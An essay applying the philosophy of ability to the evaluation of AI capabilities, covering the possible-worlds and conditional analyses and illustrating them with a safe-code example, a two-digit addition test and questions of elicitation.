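# What counts as an AI system's ability to bring about an outcome

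## What it means to say that a system can do something

A sentence of the form "S can do X" or "S is able to do X" ascribes an ability to a person or a system. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such sentences true. People who test AI systems face the same question, though they usually call abilities "capabilities". The question becomes hard when nobody has ever got the system to do X, or when the system has no plan for doing it.

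Suppose a safe opens with only one of the 100 codes from 00 to 99. A system can enter any code on the keypad but has no information about which one is right. In one version the safe locks permanently after a wrong code, and in the other it allows any number of tries. Can the system open the safe in each version?

A system that picks a code at random has a one in 100 chance of opening the safe that locks for good. A system that enters the codes in order will open the other safe within 100 tries, and will take 50.5 tries on average if every code is equally likely. A system that keeps no record of its failures and picks at random each time has only about a 63% chance of opening that safe within 100 tries. People who accept these figures may still disagree about whether the system can open either safe. In both cases, some pair of keys would open the door and the system is free to press them,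 but it does not know which pair. Views of ability differ on how much this lack of knowledge matters.

### Kinds of ability

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "can" to mean several different things. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, has the specific ability to serve, meaning she can do it there and then. Another player with the same training, miles from any court and without a racquet, has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) gives this example and records a disagreement over which kind of ability is more basic. One proposal is that a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. The rival proposal is that a general ability is just a specific ability that the agent has under a certain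 range of circumstances. The distinction matters for testing because a test shows what a system does at one time and in one setting, and the tester usually wants to conclude something general from it.

How wide the range must be is a separate question, and Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, argues that philosophers sometimes confuse the two. He describes four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while music is playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can do it with any music. All four keep their abilities when no music is playing, so all four have a general ability in the tennis player's sense. But their abilities differ in which circumstances count when someone assesses them. Appealing to normal circumstances does not help, because memory competitions take place in near silence,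 and by that standard none of the four could memorise a pack. Kittle concludes that a phrase like "able to memorise a pack of cards" picks out a useful property only together with a set of circumstances.

If the description includes the fact that a tennis champion is under anaesthetic, hobbled and seriously ill, then a mediocre player has the ability to beat her. This may seem to make abilities too easy to have, but Kittle accepts the result. He replies that this is a real ability, since a person who has never played tennis lacks even that, and that it is different from the ability to beat the champion in good health. The reply applies fairly directly to AI systems. Even if a model can do X with a certain prompt and a certain tool, that doesn't establish what it can do without them.

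Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was in one sense able to roll a six, because she did. Mele (2003), in *Agents' abilities*, calls this a simple ability and separates it from the ability to do something intentionally, which takes some control over the result. He adds a more reliable kind of ability, the kind someone needs to promise a result responsibly. Suppose the system at the safe that locks for good enters 37 and the door opens. It was able to open the safe in the simple sense, but nobody who lacked the code could responsibly have promised that beforehand. Philosophers disagree about how much control an intentional ability requires, and control probably comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Matthew Mandelkern to the idea that there is a controlled sense of ability at all.

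The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend on the agent, from wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, illustrates the distinction with a guitarist. She has the narrow ability to play if she has the skill and her mind and body are in a state to use it, so she lacks it when she is sound asleep or fully paralysed. She has the wide ability if her surroundings also allow her to play. Even in perfect health, she lacks it when the only guitar is in a closet that nobody can open, or when a bully will tackle her if she reaches for it. Vihvelin holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have exactly the same narrow abilities. Two copies of one language model are close to exact duplicates. If an engineer connects only one copy to a calculator, their wide abilities will differ but their narrow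 abilities will not, provided the calculator counts as part of the surroundings.

Vihvelin distinguishes general ability from narrow ability. A native English speaker with laryngitis still knows English, so she keeps the general ability to speak it, but she lacks the narrow ability until her voice returns.

### Dispositions, opportunities and propensities

Abilities resemble dispositions, which are properties that show themselves under a certain stimulus. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a person has the ability to raise her arm even while it hangs at her side. The comparison also explains how a thing can keep a property that fails to show. A fragile vase wrapped in packing survives a knock but is still fragile. Philosophers call an obstacle like the packing a mask.

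Philosophers disagree about whether abilities are dispositions. Vihvelin thinks that the narrow abilities that matter for free will are dispositions or bundles of them. In an objection quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clarke describes a person whom some obstacle would stop if she tried to act, where neither the obstacle nor its effect is up to her. She may still have the underlying capacity, but whether she exercises it is not up to her, and in one ordinary sense she is unable to act.

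An opportunity depends on circumstances, and sometimes "can" means only that someone has an opportunity. The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that "he can" may ascribe an ability, an opportunity, or both. Kittle illustrates opportunity alone with a British citizen, who is able to apply for a British passport whether or not he could fill in the form correctly. The system at the safe has an opportunity in this sense as soon as it controls the keypad.

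A propensity is how often a system does something in given circumstances, whether or not anyone asked for it. Propensity and ability can differ widely. A model may be able to write an insulting letter but never do so in ordinary use, while another may often try to prove hard theorems without ever producing a valid proof. Records of ordinary use mainly measure propensity, so the absence of a behavior from those records does not show that the system is incapable of it.

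### The parts of a test

To test for an ability, an evaluator has to fix the system, the task, the success condition and the background conditions. The success condition determines which results count as doing the task. The background conditions are everything else about the test, such as the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools, the time and any filters. Each of these can be fixed in many ways, as shown by the addition of two-digit numbers, one of the examples Harding and Sharadin use in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*

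The system might be a language model alone. Harding and Sharadin take a model to be its parameters and architecture, and they regard this as largely a convention. An evaluator who treated a model and its calculator as one system would be testing a different system, which would very likely get a perfect score on arithmetic.

A test of two-digit addition can draw on 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers. In 3,645 of them, the units add up to ten or more, so the sum requires a carry. A model that added each column correctly but never carried would get 55% of all the pairs right, but it would score 100% if the evaluator happened to leave out the pairs that require a carry. Harding and Sharadin make the general point with the example of an expert who claims to recognise forgeries of Ming dynasty vases. Testing the expert on Yuan dynasty vases is good evidence of this ability only if the two kinds of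 vase are similar enough.

The natural success condition is that the model's output must match the sum. Given 38 + 47, a strict version accepts only the digits 85, while a looser one also accepts "eighty-five" or a sentence that contains the number. Harding and Sharadin also allow conditions on a model's internal states. For example, an evaluator could require the model to represent certain properties of the numbers, or carry out a certain sort of computation, to reach its answer.

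The prompt stands out among the background conditions because a language model can't process the pair (38, 47) until the evaluator turns it into text. The evaluator could write "What is 38 + 47?", put several solved sums before the question, or ask the model to show its working. The evaluator also chooses the sampling procedure, the rule by which software picks each next piece of text from the scores that the model computes. With some procedures, the same prompt can yield 85 on one run and 75 on the next.

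A wrong answer can thus have several causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists accidental instability in generation, ambiguous wording and errors in extracting the answer, and so treats a single failed item as an observation, not a diagnosis. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items. A single right answer calls for the same caution, because a program that always prints 85 gets 38 + 47 right, along with 65 other pairs.

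In the safe example, the lock works the same way however the evaluator describes the task, but she has to decide whether the number of tries allowed is part of that task or a background condition. If the number of tries is part of the task, opening a safe that allows another try after a mistake and opening one that doesn't are two different abilities. If it is a background condition, they are the same ability, exercised under easier conditions in the first case.

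### Unelicited and unplanned

An ability is unelicited when nobody has drawn the performance out of the system. What people want to know in such a case is whether there is anything to draw out. Evaluators use "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and this work runs from better prompts to brief further training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) divides capabilities into latent ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. (Steering means changing a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters.)

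The division is useful, but less clean than it looks. The same paper counts a capability as present when the model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. If a model adds correctly only after one unusual kind of prompt, whether it has the capability by this rule depends on how many prompts of that kind the evaluator includes. Training also makes the division harder to draw. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives "She can understand French provided she takes classes" as an example of potentiality, which it contrasts with competence. A model that adds correctly only after training is in some ways like the person before her classes. A few minutes of training on the answer format looks more like telling her which form to fill in, and there is no obvious point where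 one kind of help becomes the other.

An ability is unplanned when the system has no plan that leads to the outcome. The system may already have brought about the outcome, perhaps more than once, but it is unclear whether doing so without a plan counts as being able to do it.

A system can meet one of the two conditions without the other, because one concerns what people have so far got out of the system and the other concerns how it is set up to reach the result. Suppose a program that presses keys at random, with nothing in it that represents the safe, opened the door yesterday. It has a recorded success but had no plan. A model that has written out a procedure, to enter 00, then 01, and so on until the door opens, has a plan for the safe with unlimited tries. If nobody has ever connected it to a keypad, nobody has seen it carry the plan out. More testing could show whether it can. Testing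 the random program further would show how often it opens the door, but wouldn't resolve the doubt about its missing plan.

### Whether only agents have abilities

Talk of plans suggests an agent, and some philosophers think that only agents have abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" only for powers that relate an agent to an action. By this definition, a glass has dispositions but no abilities. A person's power to speak French is an ability, but her power to understand French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. The entry acknowledges that action and agency are contentious notions with vague borders.

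Ordinary speech is less strict. People say that a lift can carry eight passengers, that certain enzymes are unable to digest fibrous proteins, and that GPT-4 is able to pass a bar exam. Harding and Sharadin take this usage as a reason to borrow from the philosophy of human ability in analysing models. They call language models non-agents for convenience and add that their analysis does not depend on the label.

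Explaining ability through trying is harder for things like enzymes, which do not try to do anything. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, considers two responses. A defender of trying can look for an implicit agent, such as the person using a lift, and dismiss the remaining cases as reports of what the circumstances permit. Or she can explain ability by what happens under test conditions instead. The second response easily covers enzymes and models, but Mandelkern questions whether the added generality justifies the loss of predictive power. The choice matters for language models because it is unclear what would count as a model trying.

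### The views in outline

On the most permissive view, a system can do X if it does X in at least one possible case of the relevant sort. On another view, which Harding and Sharadin have adapted for machine-learning models, a system can do X if it would do X if it tried. Others require the system to succeed often enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for example, sets a threshold on the probability of success that is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Some philosophers connect ability with know-how, so that a person who can do X also knows how to do it. Definitions in formal logic usually require the agent to have a strategy that works, and the stricter ones require that strategy to prescribe the same action in all situations the agent cannot tell apart. The view closest to evaluators' practice is that a model can do whatever a modest amount of elicitation will draw out of it.

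## First view: success in some possible case is enough

On the most permissive view of ability, S can do X if and only if S does X in at least one possible case that fits the relevant facts. Philosophers call a complete possible case a possible world, and they call a world accessible if it is compatible with those facts. On this view, "S must do X" means that S does X in every accessible world. David Lewis gave an influential statement of the view in 1976. Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, defined "can" as compatibility with some body of facts or rules, and "must" as following logically from it.

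*Week 1*, a seminar handout (Mandelkern 2024), quotes Lewis's illustration. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule it out. Lewis's larynx and nervous system don't, so relative to those facts he can speak Finnish. But he has had no training, and relative to that further fact he can't speak it. Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only because the speaker has changed which facts he holds fixed.

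### How context picks the facts

Speakers rarely say which facts they are holding fixed, so listeners have to work it out from the conversation. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, the fullest recent defence of the view, shows how the truth of "Charley can play the piano" depends on those facts. The sentence can be true of a trained pianist on an Arctic expedition with no piano, if the speaker holds his training fixed and lets his surroundings vary. If he has a broken arm, the sentence is false when the speaker holds the injury fixed but still true when she does not. It can also be true of someone who has never had a lesson, when the question is which instruments his disability would allow him to learn.

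The view therefore needs no separate theories of general and specific ability. A speaker who holds fixed the tennis player's lack of a racquet will say that she can't serve, while one who holds fixed only her training will say that she can. Schwarz finds it hard to believe that "can" just happens to have dozens of unrelated meanings. On this view it has one meaning, and listeners only have to work out which facts the speaker is holding fixed.

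On this view, "can" has the same meaning when applied to things that have no intentions. Hydrangeas can grow in a place if they grow there in some accessible case with the same soil and climate. A phone can connect to a network, and steel can withstand 1000 °C, without trying to do anything. Permission works similarly, except that rules rather than physical facts determine which cases are accessible. The view also explains why "ought" implies "can", since a person who does X in the best accessible cases does X in at least one accessible case. A rival theory that ties ability to trying or control would have to explain separately why so many languages use the same words for all these kinds of possibility.

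According to Schwarz, Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata because of his fingers and his years of practice. Other possible worlds are only a way of describing what those features of Charley make possible, so the view avoids the seemingly odd claim that he can play because of what happens in one of those worlds.

Not everyone accepts the formula even as a description. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes Lewis to mean logical compatibility and points out that an ape's speaking Finnish is logically compatible with the facts about its larynx. Garrett's own speaking Finnish is also compatible with the fact that Trump is President, but he can't speak Finnish relative to that fact. A defender can answer most of this by holding the laws of nature fixed along with the facts about the larynx and letting context exclude irrelevant facts, but this answer depends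 heavily on context. Garrett also reports the philosopher James Van Cleve's complaint that if a man menaced by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts but not others, and no set of facts is better than any other, there is no answer to whether he can escape.

### The first ten digits of pi

Suppose Cyril does not know the first ten digits of pi. He can still say any ten digits in any order he likes, and one of those sequences is correct. So there is an accessible case in which he recites the first ten digits of pi. The permissive view therefore implies that he can recite them, although most people would say that he can't.

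Schwarz answers that the sentence has two readings. Cyril can recite the digits *effectively*, because there is something he can do that would amount to reciting them, but not *transparently*, because he doesn't know which words to utter. The ambiguity is easier to hear in a less trivial example. Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. In one sense he can clearly play Eddie's favourite piece, and most people can't. In another sense he can't, because he wouldn't know what to play if someone asked him for Eddie's favourite piece.

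S can do X effectively if S does X in some accessible case. S can do X transparently if, in some accessible case, S does X as the result of a decision that warrants believing that S will do X if X is under S's control at all. The final condition covers people who underrate themselves. Dotty is in a room with one door, which is unlocked but which she believes is locked. Her decision to open it would not warrant believing that it will open, only that it will open if she is able to open it. Schwarz counts that as enough, and surely she can open the door. If there were three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong one would lock them all, she could get out only by luck.

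Suppose the right code is 37 at the safe that locks for good after a wrong code. The system can enter 37, which would open the safe, so it can open the safe effectively. It can't do so transparently, because it doesn't know the code and no decision open to it would warrant the belief that the door will open. With unlimited tries, the same system can open the safe on both readings even without knowing the code, provided it can decide to enter the codes in order until one works. Even the system that keeps no record of its failures has about a 99.3% chance of success within 500 random tries, so a decision to carry on until the door opens warrants the belief that it will.

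Choosing the facts more carefully would not remove the need for the second reading. If the facts ruled out the cases in which the system opens the safe, they would also rule out its entering 37, because these are the same cases. But the system plainly can enter 37. Schwarz therefore leaves the accessible cases alone and restricts what counts as doing X in them. He points out that speakers already do this. They say that a woman with a paralysed left arm can't move it, although she could lift it with her right hand, because they don't have that kind of movement in mind. In the terms used for tests, Schwarz restricts the success condition and leaves the background conditions unchanged.

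The transparent reading matters most in questions about what someone ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, it would be reasonable to advise a person to enter 37 but pointless to advise her to open the safe, and nobody would blame her for failing to open it. Still, Schwarz's definition requires less knowledge than one might expect. He accepts that Cyril could recite the digits transparently if Cyril gave the right sequence a probability of only 0.4 and every other sequence a much lower one. A system with the same confidence in 37 would presumably be able to open the safe that locks for good, though it might fail.

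### Kenny's two objections

In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability can't be a kind of possibility, because it doesn't follow the logical rules for possibility. Logicians write ◇A for "A is possible", meaning that A holds in some accessible case, and □A for "A is necessary", meaning that A holds in every accessible case. Kenny read ◇A as "the agent can bring it about that A".

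A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime. Kenny says that this player doesn't have the ability to hit the bull and couldn't repeat the performance. The permissive view seems to imply that he does have it. The facts a speaker holds fixed are facts about the actual world, so the actual world is always compatible with them and therefore accessible. If the player actually hits the bull, he hits it in an accessible case, so on this view he can hit it.

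The principle under attack is A → ◇A, which logicians call T. In extracts that Mandelkern reproduces, Kenny gives further counterexamples. Pope Pius XII delivered English speeches that he had learned by heart, but was not able to speak English in the normal sense. Kenny himself could never remember how to spell "seize" and got it right by guessing half the time. He allows that a single success may be enough where the task is too hard for luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. But a law of logic would have to hold for every success. (What lucky successes do show about an ability is a question for the view that the agent must succeed often enough.)

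A defender of possible worlds can give up T, since K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, does not contain it. One drawback, Mandelkern notes, is that T can fail only if speakers sometimes hold fixed things that are not facts. Mandelkern also describes a poor darts player who hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, and observes that nobody can comfortably assert "she cannot hit a bullseye" while leaving open that she will.

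The pack of cards remains a problem for the permissive view even if we give up T. Someone facing a well-shuffled, face-down pack can draw a card that is red or black on request, since any card will do, but she can't draw a red card on request, nor can she draw a black one. On the permissive view, if she can draw a card that is red or black, there is an accessible case in which she draws one. The card in that case is either red or black. If it is red, there is an accessible case in which she draws a red card, so she can draw a red card. If it is black, she can draw a black card by the same reasoning. The view therefore implies that she has at least one of these two abilities, when in fact she has neither.

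The disputed principle is ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B), where "∨" means "or". It is provable in K itself. K consists of the truths of propositional logic, the axiom □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the rule that B follows from A together with A → B, and the rule that whatever is provable is necessary. The proof starts from ¬A → (¬B → ¬(A ∨ B)), where "¬" means "not". This means that if A and B are both false, "A or B" is false. Since this is provable, it is necessary. Applying the axiom twice then gives □¬A → (□¬B → □¬(A ∨ B)), which means that if A and B are each impossible, "A or B" is impossible. So if "A or B" is possible, at least one of A and B is possible.

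The proof holds whichever cases are accessible, so a defender of the view can't escape the objection by choosing different facts, as she could perhaps hope to do with the darts player. She also has no weaker standard logic to adopt. The objection also applies to the safe that locks for good. Call a code a match if its last digit and the right code's last digit are both odd or both even. The system can enter a code that is either a match or a non-match, because every code is one or the other. But it can neither enter a match on request nor enter a non-match on request.

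### Brown's reply and Schwarz's

The philosopher Mark Brown accepted Kenny's examples but kept the possible worlds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he let accessibility relate a world to sets of worlds rather than to single worlds, as in the standard logics. On this proposal, an agent can do X if she does X in every case in some accessible set. Drawing the top card corresponds to a set of cases that differ in what the top card is. She draws a red or black card in all of them, but red in only some and black in only some. The proof no longer works, because "A or B" can hold in every case in a set without A holding in every case or B holding in every case. The darts player's lucky throw likewise belongs to a set that contains many misses.

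The reply keeps the word "some" but changes the view considerably, since one successful case is no longer enough. Logics of strategies similarly require that some choice work however things turn out. The result also depends heavily on what varies within a set. If the order of the pack is held fixed and the top card happens to be red, she draws a red card in every case in which she takes the top card. Likewise, if the safe's code is 37 in every case in the set, the door opens in every case in which the system enters 37, so the system counts as able to open it. To get the opposite answer, Brown's defender has to include cases with other codes. The reason for including them presumably has to do with what the system knows, so the sets alone do not explain why its ignorance matters.

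Kaufmann (2026) proposes a related account that also uses collections of possibilities and is meant to cover hydrangeas as well as people. On this account, the stronger demand arises when actions under some agent's control are salient, and otherwise "can" expresses plain compatibility.

Schwarz still considers single cases, and applies his two readings to a novice at darts. In the effective sense, she can hit the bull's-eye. To make this reading more natural, he imagines that she is recovering from an accident and someone asks which points on the wall she could reach with a dart. The bull's-eye is within her range, though points above three metres are not. In the transparent sense, she can't hit it, because no decision she could make would justify believing that she will. The control she lacks depends on what she is in a position to know. If a time-traveller told her that her next throw would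 hit the bull's-eye, she could hit it even in the transparent sense, with no more skill than before.

In the card example, Schwarz accepts Kenny's principle for the effective sense of "can" and rejects it for the transparent sense, as he confirms in a comment on his blog. The person can effectively draw a red card. She can also transparently draw a card that is red or black, since a decision to take any card warrants the belief that it will be one or the other. But no decision warrants the belief that it will be red or the belief that it will be black. "Can" still means "does in some accessible case" in the transparent sense, but the principle fails because what she does in that case must be "A or B, transparently" rather than just "A or B".

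This seems a better answer than Brown's to the safe example, because the definition itself requires the knowledge that the person lacks. But if a person can lack the transparent ability to open a safe and still open it by luck, then "She wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" should sound fine on one reading, and it sounds contradictory. Schwarz considers whether "open the safe" is ambiguous, but if it were, "She opened the safe" should have a reading on which it is false of someone who got lucky, and he can find none. He doesn't settle what the linguistic mechanism is. He also admits that the longer he thinks about the sentences that Kenny calls false, the more inclined he is to call them true.

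### A program that prints random text

The transparent reading applies only to subjects that can have beliefs. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz says that a lift cannot have beliefs, so a sentence about what a lift can do has only the effective reading. If the same is true of a language model, the permissive view applies to it without its most useful qualification, so one possible success is enough for the model to have the ability.

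This view sometimes gives the right result. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he did so only under very special conditions and had little control over his exact time. Schwarz is inclined to say that a lift can carry 5,000 kg even if it does so only when the air is between 0 and 1 °C and someone has to cool the air first. An evaluator who reports a model's best result under unusually favourable conditions is making the same kind of claim, which is fine if she states the conditions.

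The permissive view is harder to accept when success depends on chance. Schwarz imagines a program that takes a text as input and prints a genuinely random string of symbols. On the permissive view, this program can translate *War and Peace* from Russian into English, because one of its possible outputs is an English translation of the book. If that translation has three million characters and the program picks each one from 30 symbols, the chance of printing it is one in a number with about 4.4 million digits. Many language models also give every possible next piece of text some probability above zero. Unless the sampling procedure cuts off the unlikely ones, such a model can print any text that fits within its output limit, including a proof of any theorem that has a short enough proof.

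Schwarz is not sure what to say about the program, because he takes the effective sense to require that there is something the agent could do which *would* amount to X. Cyril meets this condition, since uttering certain words would amount to reciting the digits of pi. Running the program *might* amount to translating the book, but almost certainly would not. Schwarz finds the same contrast in a machine that fires darts at the press of a button. If a pseudo-random number generator sets the direction, and pressing the button now would send the dart into the bull, then Bob can hit the bull by pressing it. If the direction is genuinely random and Bob doesn't press the button, Schwarz worries that Bob may not have been able to hit the bull. If the machine fires by itself, he is tempted to say that it can hit the bull, perhaps because a random choice of direction looks a little like a decision.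 He doesn't know what to say when chance gusts of wind determine where the dart lands.

The size of the chance also seems to matter, which is odd if ability requires only that success be possible. According to quantum mechanics, someone who tries to jump has a tiny chance of rising 30 metres, but few people would say that she can jump that high. She also has a tiny chance of not leaving the ground, yet nobody concludes that she is unable to jump 10 centimetres.

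Schwarz considers excluding what Lewis called quasi-miracles, which are remarkable events of low probability. If speakers normally treat cases that contain a quasi-miracle as inaccessible, the random program can't translate *War and Peace* and the chancy dart machine can't hit the bull. But the machine can still hit any unremarkable spot on the wall, and the program can still print any particular string of gibberish, even though those results are just as improbable. Schwarz doubts that this is an improvement, because he sees no reason why the machine should be able to hit one spot and not the other. The safe example also shows that what people find remarkable is a poor basis for deciding what a program can do. A program that picks codes at random is as likely to enter 37, which opens the safe, as 36. If a one-in-100 success is improbable enough to count as a quasi-miracle, the program can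 enter 36 but not 37, and the reverse would be true if the owner had set the lock to 36.

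## Second view: the agent would succeed if it tried

People who ask whether someone can do something often want to know what would happen if she tried. According to the conditional analysis, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried. Ability therefore depends only on what would happen if S tried, whereas on the permissive view any possible success is enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Hume thought that everyone except prisoners in chains has this power. In 1912 G. E. Moore gave a version with "chose" in place of "tried". He wanted to show that a person could have acted otherwise even if earlier events determined what she did, since it may still be true that she would have done so if she had chosen to. Most later defenders preferred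 "tried", partly because people do many things without first choosing to, and because a choice can get in the way of a highly skilled performance (Kittle 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*).

The analysis gets most everyday cases right. A healthy adult would raise her arm if she tried, and would fail if she tried to lift a car. It also explains a difference that caused trouble for the permissive view. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) describe Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board. It would be at least as abnormal for her to say "The world is everything that is the case" as to hit the bullseye. But she can certainly say the sentence, and few people would agree that she can hit the bullseye. The analysis explains this because she would say the sentence if she tried, but nobody could be confident that she would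 hit the bullseye if she tried.

The analysis also explains why people think about abilities when they deliberate. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, observes that someone who can't ride a bicycle has no reason to consider cycling when she decides how to get to her office. A person deciding what to do compares the results of the things she might try, and if she knows she has an ability, she knows one of those results in advance. Other people also rely on knowing what someone can do. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine the crew of a falling plane asking whether anyone can turn on the autopilot. The crew want assurance that if the person who says "I can" tries, the autopilot will come on.

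The analysis gives exact results only if "would" is defined. Mandelkern and colleagues use a rule from Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals. A function f takes a sentence and a possible world w, and picks out the world closest to w in which the sentence is true. S can do X in w if and only if S does X in the world f(S tries to do X, w). Every world is closest to itself, so if S tries to do X in w, then S can do X in w if and only if that attempt succeeds.

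Suppose the system tries to open the safe that locks for good, and the door opens because it entered 37 by luck. By this rule, it was able to open the safe on that occasion. Kenny's hopeless darts player was likewise able to hit the bull, provided he was aiming at it. If the system never tries, the answer depends on how it would pick a code. If it would use a pseudo-random number generator whose next output is 37, it has the ability for as long as 37 is next. If the choice would be genuinely random, then "it would open the safe if it tried" is neither determinately true nor determinately false, which is how Mandelkern and colleagues treat the sentence about Susie and the bullseye. A system that would enter the codes in order if it tried can open the safe with unlimited tries, because it would eventually reach the right code.

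### Where the ability and the conditional come apart

Just as a single success proves ability on this view, a single failure disproves it, which is harder to accept. Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried. But she was surely able to hole it, so she had the ability even though the conditional is false. This case, which goes back to Austin, is a counterexample to the "only if" half of the analysis.

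A defender can reply that the analysis is about specific abilities, and that the golfer kept her general ability to hole such putts but lacked the specific ability to hole that one at that moment. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that the defender then has to treat every failed attempt as a lack of specific ability. If someone tries to pick up a coin and it slips, for example, the defender has to say that she was unable to pick it up just then.

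Sometimes trying prevents success. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and breathe abnormally. Vetter describes a poet who makes no progress when she sits down to write, but whose poems come to her while she washes the dishes.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer gives a counterexample in which the agent can't meet the "if" half of the conditional. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and can't bring himself to choose one. If he chose to take one, he would take it, since nothing is wrong with his hands. The conditional is true, but he is unable to take a sweet. In the closest world where he chooses one, the aversion doesn't stop him, so the conditional doesn't show what he can do as he is. Vetter and Jaster give the more extreme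 case of Betty, who is in a coma. She would have to be awake to try to raise her arm, so if she tried, she would raise it. Appealing to specific abilities doesn't help, because a phobic person is also unable to act on the particular occasion.

Mandelkern and colleagues give a more ordinary example. John tells Ann that he isn't able to have dinner with her because he is going to a movie. He would succeed if he tried, yet what he says can be true. Judgements about this example are less firm, because Ann could reply "Of course you're able to", which would also sound true.

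A wrongly wired lift causes a different problem for the conditional analysis. Its ground-floor and basement buttons are swapped, so John will arrive at whichever of the two floors he tries to avoid. The analysis therefore implies that he can avoid neither floor, although he will certainly avoid one of them.

### Masks, finks and dispositions

Many philosophers gave up the conditional analysis because of cases like these. Some returned to the idea after similar counterexamples turned up for dispositions. On the simplest account, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. A glass in thick packing is fragile but wouldn't break, because the packing masks its fragility. A glass that would turn to steel just before a blow landed is also fragile now but wouldn't break. Philosophers call whatever would cause this change a fink. Unlike a mask, a fink removes the disposition as soon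 as the test begins.

Finks can also work in reverse. Suppose a device would make a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touched it. The wire is not disposed to conduct electricity, even though it would conduct if a conductor touched it. Vetter points out that Lehrer's example has the same structure because the man lacks the ability but would gain it if he met the condition in the "if" clause. A gust of wind that blows a golfer's ball off course, by contrast, is a mask.

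Michael Smith, Vihvelin and Michael Fara concluded that the simple conditional was at fault, and that abilities could still be dispositions to succeed when trying. In Fara's version, S has the ability to do X in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do X when, in C, S tries to do X. In Vihvelin's more detailed version, S must have some intrinsic property, or set of properties, such that if S tried to do X and kept the property for long enough, the attempt and the property would together be a complete cause of S's doing X, as far as S's own contribution goes. The requirement to keep the property deals with finks, because the glass would have broken if it had kept its structure. Masks are no longer a problem either. A gymnast's ability to do a handstand lies mainly in lasting facts about her body and training, so she still has it on a rocking boat.

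It is less clear what these philosophers should say about people who can't try. Fara argues that nothing has a disposition to respond to a condition it can't be in. Nobody can drop a rubber ball that is nailed to a wall, so the ball isn't disposed to bounce when dropped. By the same reasoning, Betty isn't disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Vetter and Jaster side with Clarke, who objected that the nail doesn't take away the ball's bounciness and that salt in an unbreakable container is still soluble.

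Vihvelin's answer depends on how the coma works. If it disables whatever turns Betty's attempts into movements, she has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. If it only stops her from trying, she still has that disposition but lacks others, such as the disposition to form intentions in response to her desires and beliefs. Vihvelin thinks that speakers sometimes require the whole bundle of dispositions before they say Betty can raise her arm. Vetter and Jaster reply that a coma could leave the whole bundle intact. They imagine one that prevents Betty from having any mental states but preserves every mechanism that would take her from one mental state to the next. She keeps all her dispositions for adding 279 and 315 in her head, but in an important sense she can't do the sum, because she can't start it.

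Clarke's objection about what is up to the agent applies even to someone who is free to try. Suppose the system knows the code is 37, but a guard will cut the power to the keypad as soon as it presses a key. The guard only masks the system's disposition to open the safe when it tries, but whether the safe opens is no longer up to the system. Vihvelin or Fara could answer that the system has the general ability and lacks only the specific one. Clarke thinks the dispositional account is plausible for general abilities at best, and Whittle independently reached much the same conclusions in *Dispositional Abilities* (2010). The safe's owner should consider the specific ability when judging whether the contents are secure tonight, and the general ability when deciding whether to dismiss the guard.

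The dispositional account also depends on what counts as trying. Fara allows indirect attempts, such as closing one's eyes and doing long division in order to fall asleep. The poet could perhaps try to write a poem by washing the dishes. Vetter objects that this makes abilities too easy to have. Someone who can't swim can take swimming lessons, and someone who can't jump three metres high can get on a trampoline. Each does something that helps bring about the result, but that doesn't show she already had the ability.

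### The act conditional analysis

Mandelkern and colleagues keep the conditional but allow the action the agent tries to differ from the one the agent is able to do. On their act conditional analysis, S can do X if and only if there is some practically available action A such that S would do X if S tried to do A. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. A golfer who missed because of a gust of wind was able to make the shot if she would have made it by aiming to the right of a certain tree.

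The answer now depends on which actions are practically available. At the safe that locks for good, the system would enter 37 if it tried to, and entering 37 would open the door. If entering 37 is available, the system can open the safe even though it doesn't know the code. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss an almost identical case, suggested by Timothy Williamson. Lizzie may press one of 100 buttons, and exactly one of them wins a prize, but she doesn't know which. They hold that "Lizzie is able to win the prize" is not determinately true on its most prominent reading. If she told the crew of the falling plane "I can!" without knowing which of 100 buttons turned on the autopilot, the crew would be right to hold it against her.

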